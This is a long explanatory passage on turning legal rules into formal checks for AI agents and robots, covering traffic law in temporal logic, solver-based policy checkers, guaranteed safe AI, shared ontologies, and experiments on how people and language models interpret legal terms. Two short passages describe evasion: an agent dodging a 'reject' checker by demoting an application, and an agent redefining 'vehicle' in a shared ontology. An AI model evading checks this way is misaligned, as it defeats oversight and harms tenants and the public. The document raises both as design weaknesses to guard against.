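Suppose the map correctly shows that route 12 crosses the park. The solver proves that the law forbids the route if the perception software asserts vehicle(robot), and that the law permits it if the software asserts the opposite. In both proofs the conclusion follows from the premises, and an auditor could recheck every line. The proofs differ only in the premise about whether the robot is a vehicle, which the solver uses without checking it against the robot.

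If nobody has asserted either premise, the outcome depends on the designer's default. A checker that refuses any action it can't prove is permitted would keep the robot off the lawn, which is probably the better mistake. But it would also keep out a watering robot that the city had sent if nobody had recorded that robot's status.

How an action is described matters as much as the facts. Suppose the checker in the rental office blocks any call to a function named "reject" when the reason is an eviction case that the tenant won. If the agent moves the tenant's application to the bottom of the pile instead, it never calls that function, so the checker does not block it. An engineer must decide which actions amount to a rejection and route them all through the checker.

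*Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) describes a system for automated vehicles that deliberately separates evaluating the rules from gathering knowledge about the road. This makes the rules simpler to implement, but it leaves classifying the facts entirely to whoever builds the part that gathers the knowledge.

### A safe following distance in temporal logic

Researchers have gone furthest with this approach in traffic law. German law requires a driver, as a rule, to stay far enough behind the vehicle in front to stop safely even if it brakes suddenly. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, encoded this duty along with others for German highways. Temporal logic adds operators such as "always" and "at some earlier moment" to ordinary logic. The researchers first combined statutes, court decisions and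 lawyers' advice into a plain-language version of each rule, so that lawyers could check it, and then wrote the formula. In simplified form:

```
always:
    if in_same_lane(ego, other) and in_front_of(ego, other)
       and not (other started to cut in during the last 3 seconds)
    then keeps_safe_distance(ego, other)
```

Here "ego" is the automated vehicle and "other" is the vehicle ahead of it. The three seconds give the automated vehicle time to drop back after another vehicle cuts in. The researchers chose this period because the statute doesn't specify one.

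They also had to define a safe distance. Their formula takes the distance the automated vehicle needs to stop, subtracts the distance the vehicle ahead needs, and adds the distance the automated vehicle covers before it reacts:

d = v²/(2a) − u²/(2b) + v × t

v and u are the speeds of the automated vehicle and the one ahead, a and b are their maximum braking rates, and t is the reaction time. Maierhofer and colleagues set a at 10 m/s², b at 10.5 m/s² and t at 0.3 seconds. If both vehicles travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the required distance is 45 − 42.9 + 9, or about 11 meters.

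*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) encodes the same duty with a reaction time of one second, which raises the distance to 32 meters with the braking values above. If the reaction time stays at 0.3 seconds but the automated vehicle can brake at only 8 m/s², the distance is 22 meters. Maximum braking depends partly on the road surface, as Esterle and colleagues point out, so the car also has to estimate how slippery the road is.

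Other vague words needed numbers too. Maierhofer and colleagues define a car as being in congestion if at least three vehicles ahead of it in its lane are moving at 10 km/h or less. German law allows overtaking only at a "substantially higher speed," and a court had set the minimum difference for trucks at 10 km/h. Esterle and colleagues applied the same figure to cars because they had no other. They call assigning such numbers "concretization" and capturing a rule's logical structure "codification." Through codification, they found that the highway right of way contradicts the duty to let cars merge in turn where a lane ends, and that the regulations don't make either rule an exception to the other.

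Both groups tested their formulas on recordings of human drivers. Of the more than 2,500 vehicles that Maierhofer and colleagues evaluated, 63% kept the safe distance and 37% obeyed every rule tested. Esterle and colleagues found that drivers in their German recordings were too close about 8% of the time. This was much more often than an earlier study had found, because Esterle and colleagues accounted for reaction time.

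The recordings also helped Esterle and colleagues find errors in their predicates. If nearly every driver violates a formula, the formula is probably wrong. Intermediate violation rates are harder to interpret. By their definition, roughly a quarter of the lane changes left too little room for the car behind, which could mean that people change lanes dangerously or that the definition is too strict. Lawyers might help settle such questions, but few have been involved. In later work on intersections, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff list nine earlier formalizations of traffic rules, only two of which took account of court decisions and feedback from lawyers.

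Researchers also disagree about how exact the rules should be. Maierhofer and colleagues argue that traffic law is imprecise because courts must often decide without good evidence, whereas automated vehicles record the scene and can apply exact thresholds. *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) observes that people can reliably apply traffic rules, and concludes that the rules depend on how vehicles are arranged on the road rather than on accurate comparisons of their speeds. If that is right, a car that follows an exact formula may follow a slightly different rule from the one the drivers around it follow.

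Whatever numbers the researchers choose, other software evaluates the predicates before the monitor receives them. If the car's cameras miss a motorcycle, the distance rule has no other vehicle to apply to, and the monitor reports full compliance. *SanDRA* (2025) uses the same rule to constrain a language model that makes driving decisions, and describes the meaning of the predicate "precedes" as "self-explanatory." The meaning is clear for two cars in one lane, but less clear when a motorcycle is riding between lanes.

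### Where formalized traffic law stops

Traffic law is a favorable case for formalization. Prakken studied the Dutch rules in *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* and found them fairly precise, stable and few in number. Existing logics can also handle conflicts between the rules. Drivers must keep right, but they needn't in a motorway traffic jam, and a police officer's instruction overrides both rules. An engineer can encode this with priorities or explicit exceptions.

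A general clause in the Dutch Road Traffic Act forbids anyone to endanger or impede traffic. It creates an unwritten exception to every more specific rule, so a car must not do what a specific rule permits if that would be dangerous. A program can store this exception but will apply it only to dangers that somebody has described to it. Case law doesn't supply the missing descriptions. Prakken found the decisions on liability too varied to yield clear instructions for driving.

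Many other terms are clear to people but hard to apply from sensor data. Dutch road users must not cut across a military column or a motorized funeral procession, and drivers must give way to people who have difficulty moving. Prakken cites a 2014 report that Google's car detected pedestrians only as moving columns of pixels, so it could not have recognized a police officer waving at traffic to stop. Perception software has improved greatly since then, but better perception doesn't settle how many cars make a funeral procession.

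Prakken compares three ways to make a self-driving car obey the law. Designers can try to rule out illegal behavior in advance, which works only if they can predict what the car will encounter. They can have the car reason about the law as it drives, which requires it to interpret the law and classify situations. Or they can train it on many examples, which doesn't guarantee that it will obey the law. He argues that all three need a formal statement of the law, if only to test the car against.

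For vague terms, he suggests that developers need a compliance policy, a concrete instruction that keeps the car within the law, rather than the full legal meaning. Government, industry and perhaps insurers could agree on such policies. The proposal is sensible where caution does little harm, since a car can usually leave an extra ten meters. But caution can cause problems even on the road, and police in California stopped a Google car that was holding up traffic at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone. Caution is harder for a tenant-screening agent, because giving one applicant the benefit of the doubt may deny another the apartment.

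A checker that enforces every rule strictly could also leave an automated car waiting behind a stationary vehicle because passing it would mean crossing a lane marking. Prakken notes that people accept some illegal driving, including this maneuver when nothing is coming. He therefore thinks rules should guide an automated car rather than govern it completely.

### Policy checkers that read text

Agents that work in offices receive most of their facts as text, so their checkers must translate that text into formal statements before a solver can test it. The best-known commercial example is Automated Reasoning checks, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) made generally available in August 2025. A company uploads a policy document, and the service drafts variables, each described in plain language, and logical rules that connect them. The company can correct both the variables and the rules. When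 a chatbot answers a question, language models translate the question and the answer into statements about those variables. A solver then determines whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them or is merely consistent with them.

Suppose the landlord's policy has a variable called tenant_won and a rule that cases the tenant won don't count. The screening agent writes, "Her case ended in a dismissal, so it counts against her." The solver reports a contradiction if the translator sets tenant_won to true, but finds none if the translator sets it to false. The landlord can settle this in advance for dropped cases by adding to the variable's description that a case dropped by the landlord who filed it is a win for the tenant, though the translator still has to recognize such cases.

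AWS advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy," which is its own figure. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless et al., 2025), also from AWS, describes a closely related method and reports soundness above 99% on its benchmarks, meaning that the system almost never certified an invalid answer. It achieves this by translating the same text several times and checking that the translations are logically equivalent. This should catch careless errors, but translations that all contain the same misreading of "won" will still pass the check. Soundness also doesn't measure how many correct answers the system fails to certify.

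Claude's error rate in *Know Your Limits* was far higher, but the tasks and safeguards differ too much to compare the results directly. The gap still suggests that accuracy depends heavily on how the translation is checked. Neither result would necessarily hold for a landlord's policy.

Academic systems use various substitutes for a human reader:

- *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) prepares training data for translators. A language model writes questions and answers from policy documents, then translates them into SMT-LIB, a standard input language for solvers, so the examples to imitate are themselves a model's readings.
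- *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) turns an agent's instructions into Cedar, an open-source language for access permissions. A "hard critic" checks the syntax and looks for contradictions, and a "soft critic" judges whether the rules reflect the spirit of the instructions.
- *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) splits an airline's policy into numbered requirements and checks that each has at least one rule and that each rule has a requirement. A back-translator then describes each rule in English without seeing the original, and the system compares the two texts.

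The airline system's final test is agreement with a language model that acts as a judge. The judge reads the policy and the same conversation the agent had seen when it proposed an action. As the paper acknowledges, this measures whether the formal rules match the model's interpretation of the policy. It can't reveal a false premise in the conversation, such as a passenger's lie about a medical emergency, because the judge reads the same lie as the agent.

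Some rules avoid this problem because they depend on recorded facts. *interwhen* (2026) uses language models to write checking programs in ordinary code or in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. One example is a shop's rule that credit for a canceled order must go back to the original payment source. The shop's database presumably records both the cancellation and the payment source, so the agent can look them up instead of judging them. Rules such as "prioritize customer satisfaction" have no such record, and *interwhen* identifies them as especially hard to check.

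### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, makes a more ambitious proposal, in which people would supply a model of the world along with the rules. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may concern a probability, for example that the chance of a violation stays below a fixed limit.

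For the park robot, engineers would model the paths, the lawn, the weather and how the wheels slip. The specification might require that the robot touch the lawn on fewer than one trip in a million. Before each trip, the verifier would search for a proof that the proposed route meets that limit. The proof would use the engineers' category of "lawn", so the robot's learned categories would not affect what the word means. But if the engineers had divided the ground into path and lawn before the city seeded a new bed, the proof would not show whether the route avoids the seedlings.

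Andrew Dickson made a broader version of this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that a proof is about symbols and applies to the physical world only as far as the model is accurate and someone has measured the starting conditions. He thought the most worrying threats, such as those involving biology, were too complex to model well enough. Supporters of formal verification can answer that a useful model need not cover everything. It can describe a narrow domain and overestimate the dangers where knowledge is poor, and a simple backup system can take over when observations stop matching its predictions. This answer is stronger for a power grid than for a city park, where children, dogs and gardeners often do things the engineers did not include in the model.

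Even an accurate world model has to be connected to the robot's sensors. If the robot's camera mistakes turf for paving, the proof will be about the wrong situation. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) treats linking sensor data to structured knowledge as one of the central unsolved problems of autonomous agents. He also considers it currently impossible for AI components to achieve the failure rates that safety-critical tasks call for, around one in 100 million hours of operation.

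The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to test the approach in its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed. The programme launched in 2024 with a budget of £59 million. ARIA planned to build tools for writing world models and specifications, train AI systems to use them, and try the results in areas such as energy and telecommunications. It appears to have since shifted its emphasis from training dedicated AI systems to the tools themselves, which any sufficiently capable model could use. Better tools would make world models easier to write and audit, but experts would still have to define the terms in those models, such as what counts as a lawn.

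### A shared ontology outside the model

Developers of software agents have recently begun to keep the categories in a separate component. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (Feng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys several such systems. In LAMP, three agents that plan, build and verify consult the same formal ontology while they work, instead of relying only on what their models learned in training. Agentology goes further and makes the ontology, rather than each agent's instructions, the main thing engineers design.

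Feng and colleagues argue that agents need a shared ontology because they may otherwise disagree about when a task is complete, what evidence is sufficient or which actions someone has authorized. It would give them common definitions and make conflicts between goals easier to detect. Feng and colleagues present this mainly as future work, and they note that an ontology can't decide which values a system should adopt and that consistent meanings don't guarantee correct facts. For example, ten agents that share a definition of "eviction case" can all accept the same mistaken court record.

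Some of these systems also let agents help maintain the ontology. OntoCodex, for example, uses several agents to add concepts to an existing ontology. If an agent could redefine "vehicle" to exclude delivery robots, it could drive across the lawn without breaking the park rule. Feng and colleagues therefore want checks on where a proposed change came from, human oversight, and a way to restore earlier versions.

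### Who classifies the facts

The designs differ in what people settle beforehand and in which component classifies the case at hand:

| Design | What people settle in advance | What classifies the case at hand |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic rules in temporal logic | Thresholds and the definition of each predicate | The car's perception software |
| Solver-based policy checks | Variables, their descriptions and the rules | A language model that translates text, or a company database |
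| Guaranteed safe AI | The world model and the safety specification | The software that matches sensor readings to states of the model |
| Shared ontology | Categories and the relations between them | The agents and tools that enter information |

Facts still have to be classified under all of these designs. The traffic formulas reduce this task most clearly, because once engineers have defined a safe distance, the car only has to measure speeds, positions and grip. A policy checker moves much of the task from the agent to a translator, which helps if the translator makes different mistakes from the agent. Guaranteed safe AI stops the agent from choosing the categories but still needs software to apply them. A shared ontology does less on its own, since the agents may go on classifying facts as before.

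An agent can avoid classifying a fact if the law makes an official record decisive. Suppose the city registered every delivery robot and listed which ones may enter the park. A robot would only have to look up its serial number, because a city official would already have decided whether it counts as a vehicle. A register works for machines the city can inspect beforehand, but it can't list every patch of ground a gardener seeded this morning.

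## Experiments on people who encode or apply the same rule

Officials who decide which delivery robots may enter the park also have to interpret "vehicle", and they might interpret it differently. If two officials would disagree about one robot in five, the same rate of disagreement between a machine and either official doesn't show that the machine's categories differ from human ones. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how much people diverge when they encode or apply the same rule.

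### One commute and 52 programs

*Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), by Shay, Hartzog and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 52 programmers each automated the enforcement of speed limits. Speed limits seem easy to automate because both the limit and the car's speed are numbers. Speeding is also a strict liability offense, as a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog points out, so nobody has to establish why the driver did it. A sensor in a car recorded its speed over an hour-long commute. Each programmer worked alone to write a program that compared the recording with the speed limits and issued mock tickets.

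The programmers worked in three groups. One had instructions to enforce the letter of the law, another had instructions to enforce its intent, and the third had a detailed specification that had been through legal review. The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit, and the letter group's programs issued far more than the intent group's. The specification reduced the differences between programs but didn't eliminate them.

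A speed limit doesn't specify when one offense ends and the next begins, or whether a driver barely over the limit should get a ticket. Suppose the limit is 55 mph and a sensor takes a reading every second. A driver goes 57 mph for two minutes, slows to 54 for five seconds, then drives at 62 for one minute before slowing down for good.

| What the program counts as an offense | Tickets |
|---|---|
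| Each reading above the limit | 180 |
| Each unbroken stretch above the limit | 2 |
| Each stretch above the limit, ignoring dips shorter than ten seconds | 1 |
| Each unbroken stretch more than 5 mph above the limit | 1 |
| Each unbroken stretch more than 10 mph above the limit | 0 |

These five hypothetical programs use the same speed for the car at every moment and differ only in how they interpret the rule. Even the two that issue one ticket differ, because one penalizes the whole drive and the other only the last minute.

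A police officer rarely has to decide how many tickets a continuing traffic offense deserves, because pulling the driver over ends the offense and she normally writes one ticket. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, argue that some laws implicitly assume leniency and discretion, which perfect enforcement would remove. They want anyone who automates one stage of law enforcement to preserve human judgment at another. Some automated systems already include leniency that a person chose, such as the grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds that red-light cameras often allow.

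Hartzog, a law professor, told Ars Technica in 2013 that turning a simple law into code is "significantly more complicated than one thought" (*Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"*). But the programmers had no legal training, and no court reviewed their tickets. Someone whose program fined a commuter hundreds of times for one drive would probably have changed it after the first complaint. Some of the variation also arose because the researchers gave the groups different instructions. The differences among programmers with the same specification are therefore the most informative result.

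### Three coders and the Copyright Act

In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) tested whether lawyers agree more than programmers do. Three legally trained research assistants encoded parts of Australia's Copyright Act over two weeks. They had already worked together on a larger project, and all used the same coding language. They first defined their terms, such as "is a computer program," and then wrote rules that connected them.

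In the first week, the coders encoded four exceptions to copyright infringement without communicating with each other. At the start of the second week, they met for two hours and agreed on a list of key terms. They then worked separately again, on three different sections of the act. Witt and colleagues measured similarity by dividing the number of terms or rules that two coders shared by the average number the two had written. They calculated this once with the code as submitted and again after correcting superficial differences such as capitalization and verb tense.

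| Average similarity between two coders | Week 1 | Week 2, after agreeing on terms |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as submitted | 4% | 58% |
| Terms, after cleanup | 40% | 85% |
| Rules, as submitted | 0% | 1% |
| Rules, after cleanup | 17% | 39% |

The first row exaggerates the disagreement because a computer compared the terms character by character, so it counted two spellings of one idea as different terms. The cleaned-up figures are fairer, and they suggest that agreeing on terms helped a good deal, but that most rules still differed even when the coders shared most of their vocabulary.

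Some of these differences were harmless. One section gives the owner of a literary work "other than a computer program" an exclusive right to rent out certain recordings. One coder wrote this as a single rule with the condition "not a computer program," and another wrote a general rule with a separate exception, but both versions should give the same answer.

Other differences could change the outcome of a case. The act lets people use a work fairly for "research or study." One coder treated this phrase as a single term and another split it into eight, separating research from study and lecturing from teaching. An Australian court has considered research and study separately, so the single term may miss a legal distinction. The act also lists five matters to which "regard shall be had" in deciding whether a use is fair. One of the three coders recorded these as ordinary conditions rather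 than obligations, although "shall" normally makes such a list mandatory. A program based on that version couldn't detect that an official who ignored one of the five had neglected a duty.

With only three coders, the percentages could easily have come out differently. The sections changed between the weeks, so the coders couldn't improve just by getting used to the same text, but the second set may have been easier to encode consistently. Some of the increase was almost guaranteed, because the coders could consult the agreed list as they worked. Witt and colleagues compared what the coders wrote, and ran only preliminary tests of how the code would decide cases. The speed-limit experiment compared the programs' decisions directly, which is a better guide to what would happen to a driver or a tenant.

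Teams that combine legal and computing expertise may not solve the problem either. *Cod(e)ifying The Law* (2022) describes an experiment in which experts in law and computer science, working alone or in teams, built tools to advise the public about a statute. Preliminary results showed considerable variation in how the two professions understood the task.

### Which words need interpreting

Witt's coders put an asterisk next to vague terms such as "sufficient acknowledgment" to show that a person would have to interpret them. This safeguard works only if coders recognize the same terms as vague. *The challenge of open-texture in law* (Guitton, Tamo-Larrieux and colleagues, 2024) examined whether they do. In the main test, 20 of the study's 26 participants, law students from Maastricht University, worked in ten pairs to find open-textured words in four European texts: the GDPR, a related directive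 on police use of data, and two charters of human rights. Guitton and colleagues used "open texture" more broadly than Waismann did, to cover ambiguity, vagueness and contested concepts as well.

Each student read about 5,000 words and listed the open-textured ones, guided by four questions, such as whether a word was value-laden. Students then saw their partners' lists and could accept or reject each word on them. Guitton and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two people agree as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. The correction for chance matters because most words in a statute are not open-textured. If two students each flagged a tenth of the words at random, they would agree on about 82% of the words, mostly by leaving the same ones unflagged.

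Average kappa was 0.24 when the students worked alone and 0.70 once they had seen each other's lists. The ten pairs had flagged 134 words in common before the exchange and 601 afterwards.

Guitton and colleagues conclude that legal scholars can agree on which words are open-textured. The second round supports this, but a student who sees "appropriate" on a partner's list may accept it out of politeness or fatigue. The researchers checked for this by comparing which of the four questions students gave as reasons in each round, and found a similar mix. This is only weak evidence that students weren't just going along with their partners, since a student who adopted a partner's words could easily adopt the reasons too.

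The students also rated how open-textured each word was, on a scale from 1 to 5. In the second round, partners' ratings of the words they agreed on differed by an average of 1.26. Two people who picked ratings uniformly at random would differ by 1.6 on average, so the students agreed only somewhat better than chance about the degree of open texture, though Guitton and colleagues consider 1.26 a small difference.

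How much of a law looks safe to encode depends on how many people have to object to a word. 48% of the GDPR's clauses contain an open-textured word if both partners must have flagged it independently, and almost 75% do if one student's objection is enough. The second standard seems more prudent for a developer, because it takes only one litigant to bring a dispute to court. Under either standard, the students were deciding only whether a word needs interpreting, so two of them could both flag "reasonable" and still disagree completely about which steps are reasonable.

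Better instructions may not remove such disagreements. *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* (2024) found that annotators with guidelines still disagreed, though they seemed to understand the guidelines and take the work seriously. It attributes their disagreement to their finding several valid interpretations of the same provisions.

### No dogs in the restaurant

*An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida, 2020) reports a series of experiments testing whether people who interpret a rule without coding it rely more on its text, as Hart's account suggests, or on its purpose, as Fuller's does.

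In the first, 272 volunteers read about a restaurant owner who banned dogs after one ran around barking and disturbed the customers. Each volunteer judged four of eight possible violations. The last column below, calculated from the published percentages, is the chance that two randomly chosen participants would give the same answer.

| What the customer brought | Said the customer broke the rule | Chance that two people agree |
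|---|---|---|
| A quiet dog that looked like a toy | 90% | 82% |
| A guide dog | 48% | 50% |
| A stuffed dead dog | 44% | 51% |
| A robot dog | 27% | 61% |
| A cat | 23% | 65% |
| A goldfish | 7% | 87% |

Participants thought the robot dog bothered customers almost as much as a badly behaved real dog did, but only 27% said it broke the rule. They thought the quiet dog bothered hardly anyone, yet 90% said it broke the rule. These results favor Hart's view, although participants split almost evenly on whether the guide dog broke the rule.

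The second experiment used four rules, including "no vehicles in the park" and a ban on sleeping in a station. The researchers varied whether an action violated the rule's text, its purpose, both or neither. The 200 volunteers saw a violation in 93% of cases when the action went against both and in 4% when it went against neither. They saw one in 62% of cases when the action violated only the text, such as wearing brand-new shoes in a house where the owner bans shoes to keep the floor clean. They saw one in 22% of cases when it violated only the purpose, such as walking in with muddy bare feet. Participants with legal training gave similar answers, at 58% for text-only violations and 25% for purpose-only violations.

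Only the park rule didn't fit this pattern. The researchers had chosen a toy car as an example that violated the rule's text but not its purpose. Most participants apparently didn't consider it a vehicle, even though they spoke the same language as the researchers and were just as familiar with toy cars.

A third experiment, with 175 volunteers, used borderline cases, such as a driver who dictates text messages to his phone despite a law against sending texts while driving. Different groups judged whether the driver had violated the text of the rule, whether he was morally to blame, and whether he had broken the rule. Across 24 cases, judgments of rule-breaking correlated about as strongly with judgments of blame (0.61) as with judgments about the text (0.55). This result fits Fuller's view better, but Hart had also expected people to consider a rule's aims in borderline cases.

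Struchiner and colleagues found that, overall, people gave more weight to moral purposes when they judged spontaneously and relied more on the text when conditions encouraged analysis. A developer who asks people for quick reactions to the delivery robot may therefore get different answers from one who asks them to consider the wording and the purpose separately.

The volunteers came mostly through social media, were in their twenties on average, and had nothing at stake. The rules were short, and the first two experiments stated each rule's purpose, which a visitor reading a park sign has to guess. The researchers didn't check whether the violations of text they used were more serious than the violations of purpose, which could explain part of the gap between 62% and 22%.

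### Comparing a machine with more than one person

A shared formal vocabulary therefore seems to help people who already share a language and a world, but much of their disagreement remains. Witt's coders matched on 85% of their terms and still wrote mostly different rules. We should expect two AI agents that load the same formal ontology to disagree somewhat, even if their own categories were fully human.

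These experiments also left out the main ways legal systems reduce disagreement. Participants could not look up how an earlier court had decided a similar case, or appeal a decision to an authority whose answer would bind the others. The 52 programs would probably have converged quickly if a judge had ruled that one continuous stretch of speeding is one offense. The results therefore describe how far people diverge before institutions intervene, and officials who apply settled case law may diverge much less.

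These experiments still affect how anyone should test an AI agent. Suppose the landlord gives 100 court files to her screening agent and to a lawyer, and asks each which cases the tenant won. They disagree about 15. She can infer little from this number alone about whether the agent has an unusual concept of winning, so she gives the same files to a second lawyer, who disagrees with the first about 14. By that measure, the agent disagrees with the first lawyer hardly more than the second lawyer does.

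But the lawyers' 14 disagreements might all concern cases that settled before trial, while the agent's 15 include cases where the tenant won at trial and both lawyers recorded the tenant as the winner. The agent would then be making a mistake that neither lawyer makes. The landlord can find such mistakes only by checking the agent's answers on the files where the lawyers agree.

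## Experiments on language models that interpret and apply law

Researchers have run many experiments that give language models and people the same objects, contracts or court cases and compare their answers. Many of these studies used models that developers have since replaced, so it matters which model each result comes from.

### Whether models group things as people do

A model that divided up the world very differently from people should also group everyday objects differently. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an odd-one-out task, in which a model gets three objects, such as a bus, a bicycle and a pear, and picks the one least like the other two. Du and colleagues collected 4.7 million of these choices, covering 1,854 objects but less than half a percent of the possible triplets.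 To generalize to the rest, they used a computer to give each object 66 numbers and adjust them until the numbers predicted which two objects in a triplet the model would leave together.

The objects clustered much as they do when people perform the same task. Many of the 66 dimensions were easy to interpret, such as whether something is an animal or food. The study used ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which are several generations old.

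*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2025) found that language models' representations of words roughly match human categories but poorly reflect how typical an item is of its category, such as a robin being a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues grouped words by the numerical vectors that the models use to represent them. They compared the results with data from classic psychology experiments, in which people had rated the typicality of 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture.

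Shani and colleagues' explanation is that models compress information more aggressively than people do. Picking out one of 1,049 items takes about 10 bits of information, while naming one of 34 equally large categories takes only about 5, but a category discards the differences among its members. The researchers scored groupings on both the bits they use and the variation they discard. The models' groupings were more efficient by this measure, and the researchers suggest that people tolerate some inefficiency because the extra detail helps them deal with varied situations.

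For the park sign, this would mean that a model agrees with people about cars and trucks but is less reliable on the cases Hart placed in the penumbra, which tend to be less typical vehicles. The evidence is indirect, however, because the vectors represent isolated words, before the model has processed a sentence around them, whereas a legal word always appears in a rule.

Even if a model judged similarity exactly as people do, it might not apply legal categories as they do. A person and a model could agree that a bicycle is more like a car than a skateboard is, yet disagree about which of them count as vehicles. Some legal categories also don't follow similarity. Two eviction files may be identical except for one line that records who won, and whether the landlord may count the case depends on that line. For "fair," there is no set of objects to sort.

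A mismatch inside the model also does not prove that it will apply a rule differently, since very different representations can produce the same answers. Researchers have to ask a model to apply a legal term to find out how it does so.

### The ordinary meaning of "landscaping"

Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, a question in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024). He described the exercise in a separate opinion, but the chatbots' answers didn't decide the case. Newsom reasoned that language models learn from a very wide range of writing, from novels to comment threads, and so can predict how ordinary people use words.

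Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested that assumption on 138 short scenarios based on real insurance contracts. More than 1,300 American participants had already judged whether the policy covered the loss, giving about 30 answers per scenario. The researchers put the scenarios to 15 models, most of them open models with up to 70 billion parameters, plus GPT-4. Each model got every scenario with nine versions of the question. One asked whether the policy covered the loss, "yes or no". Another reversed the order to "no or yes", and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the policy covered it.

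Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same judgment in all nine versions of the question. Three models gave the same answer to every scenario when asked the basic yes-or-no question, which suggests that they weren't responding to the scenarios. In one 70-billion-parameter model, replacing "do you agree that John is covered?" with "do you agree that John is not covered?" shifted the share of scenarios in which it found coverage by 46 percentage points.

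GPT-4 gave the same judgment on every version of the question in only five scenarios, but in another 63 just one version produced a different judgment. One version asked whether the model disagreed that John was *not* covered, which many people would also get wrong. Still, a party to a lawsuit could exploit even this much inconsistency by trying different phrasings until one produced the desired answer, which critics call "prompt shopping."

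Agreement with people was moderate at best. GPT-4 did best on the basic question, where its answers explained about 60% of the variation in how many people thought the policy applied. When the researchers used the human answers to choose a cutoff, GPT-4's probabilities matched the majority view in 83% of scenarios, compared with 61% for always answering "covered".

Purushothama and colleagues argue that GPT-4's error rate of one in six defeats the purpose of consulting it about the ordinary meaning of words. This seems right for a judge who wants to know what most people think. But it doesn't show that GPT-4 understands the words less well than an ordinary person, because ordinary people also disagree with the majority. Testing that would require comparing GPT-4's error rate with how often a single participant disagreed with the others, which the study doesn't report.

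One of the study's examples also shows how hard it is to ask people and models the same question. Belinda, a sculptor, fills her bathtub with paint, and the tub cracks and damages her walls. Her insurance policy covers a sudden flow of water "from an internal source." Only 17% of participants thought it covered her, but GPT-4 strongly favored coverage. GPT-4's prompt began with an instruction to consider how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source," and a bathtub plausibly is one. The participants apparently didn't see that instruction and may have said no because paint isn't water. If so, they and GPT-4 may have understood the policy's wording the same way.

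Purushothama and colleagues report that a follow-up study by Petersen and colleagues found GPT-5 fairly robust to rephrasing when it used its reasoning mode, though its answers still didn't track human judgments well. If this robustness holds generally, the earlier instability was mostly a defect of the 2023 and 2024 models. Researchers have also begun to test whether interpretive canons make models apply rules more consistently.

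*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), a law review article by James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein, calls the use of language models to interpret law "Potemkin interpretation," because fluent text hides the absence of anything that would make the interpretation legitimate. Better test scores wouldn't answer this objection, because people accept a judge's opinion partly for the principled work behind it. The objection is a good reason for courts not to defer to a model. It has less force against an agent that interprets a rule in order to obey it, as any citizen must, provided that a court can later overrule the agent's reading.

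### A better result for "vehicle"

The most favorable evidence concerns the word "vehicle" on the park sign. In *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms* (2024), Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams used an earlier survey by the legal scholar Kevin Tobia, in which more than 2,800 English speakers judged whether things such as a bus, a bicycle and a skateboard were vehicles. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo the same questions, running each prompt 100 times to get a distribution of answers rather than a single best one. A court may care whether 95% of people or only 55% would call a bicycle a vehicle.

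Several of Engel and McAdams's prompts failed to reproduce the survey's results. The prompt that worked best asked for a belief and had the model answer on a rating scale instead of with yes or no. They then used this prompt to study the effect of telling the model which rule the word appeared in, or the rule's purpose.

Their prompt did work, but they could tell only because a survey had already shown how people answered. A judge interpreting a new word has no such answers, and if she had them she wouldn't need the model. The prompt that worked for "vehicle" might also fail for "landscaping." Legal writers have discussed whether bicycles are vehicles since 1958, and a model has probably learned from many of those discussions, but far less has been written about delivery robots. This matters because Purushothama and colleagues suggest that models answering questions about meaning likely draw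 on what people have written *about* words rather than on how people use them.

The remaining disagreement is partly over how good an interpreter has to be. Eric Martínez compared how judges, lawyers, laypeople and GPT-4 interpreted words from decided American cases. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78% of the items, and on 83% of those with a clear majority. These figures are close to the 83% in *Prompting from the bench*, but Martínez was more optimistic because the judges and lawyers in his study also departed from the lay majority. His comparison seems fairer for a robot at the park gate, because if the robot didn't decide, another fallible interpreter would have to.

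### Predicting what people find reasonable

A model might be able to predict what people will call reasonable, even though "reasonable" is a standard whose content it cannot look up in advance. *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (Arbel 2025) tested this by comparing more than 10,000 simulated judgments with those of several hundred people.

He treated each new session with a model as a separate participant in a randomized trial, rather than asking the models to define the word, since they could repeat a textbook definition. For example, some sessions got a story in which most people took a certain precaution, and others got the same story except that few people took it. Because a model in one session has no access to the others, any consistent difference between the two groups of answers must come from the changed detail.

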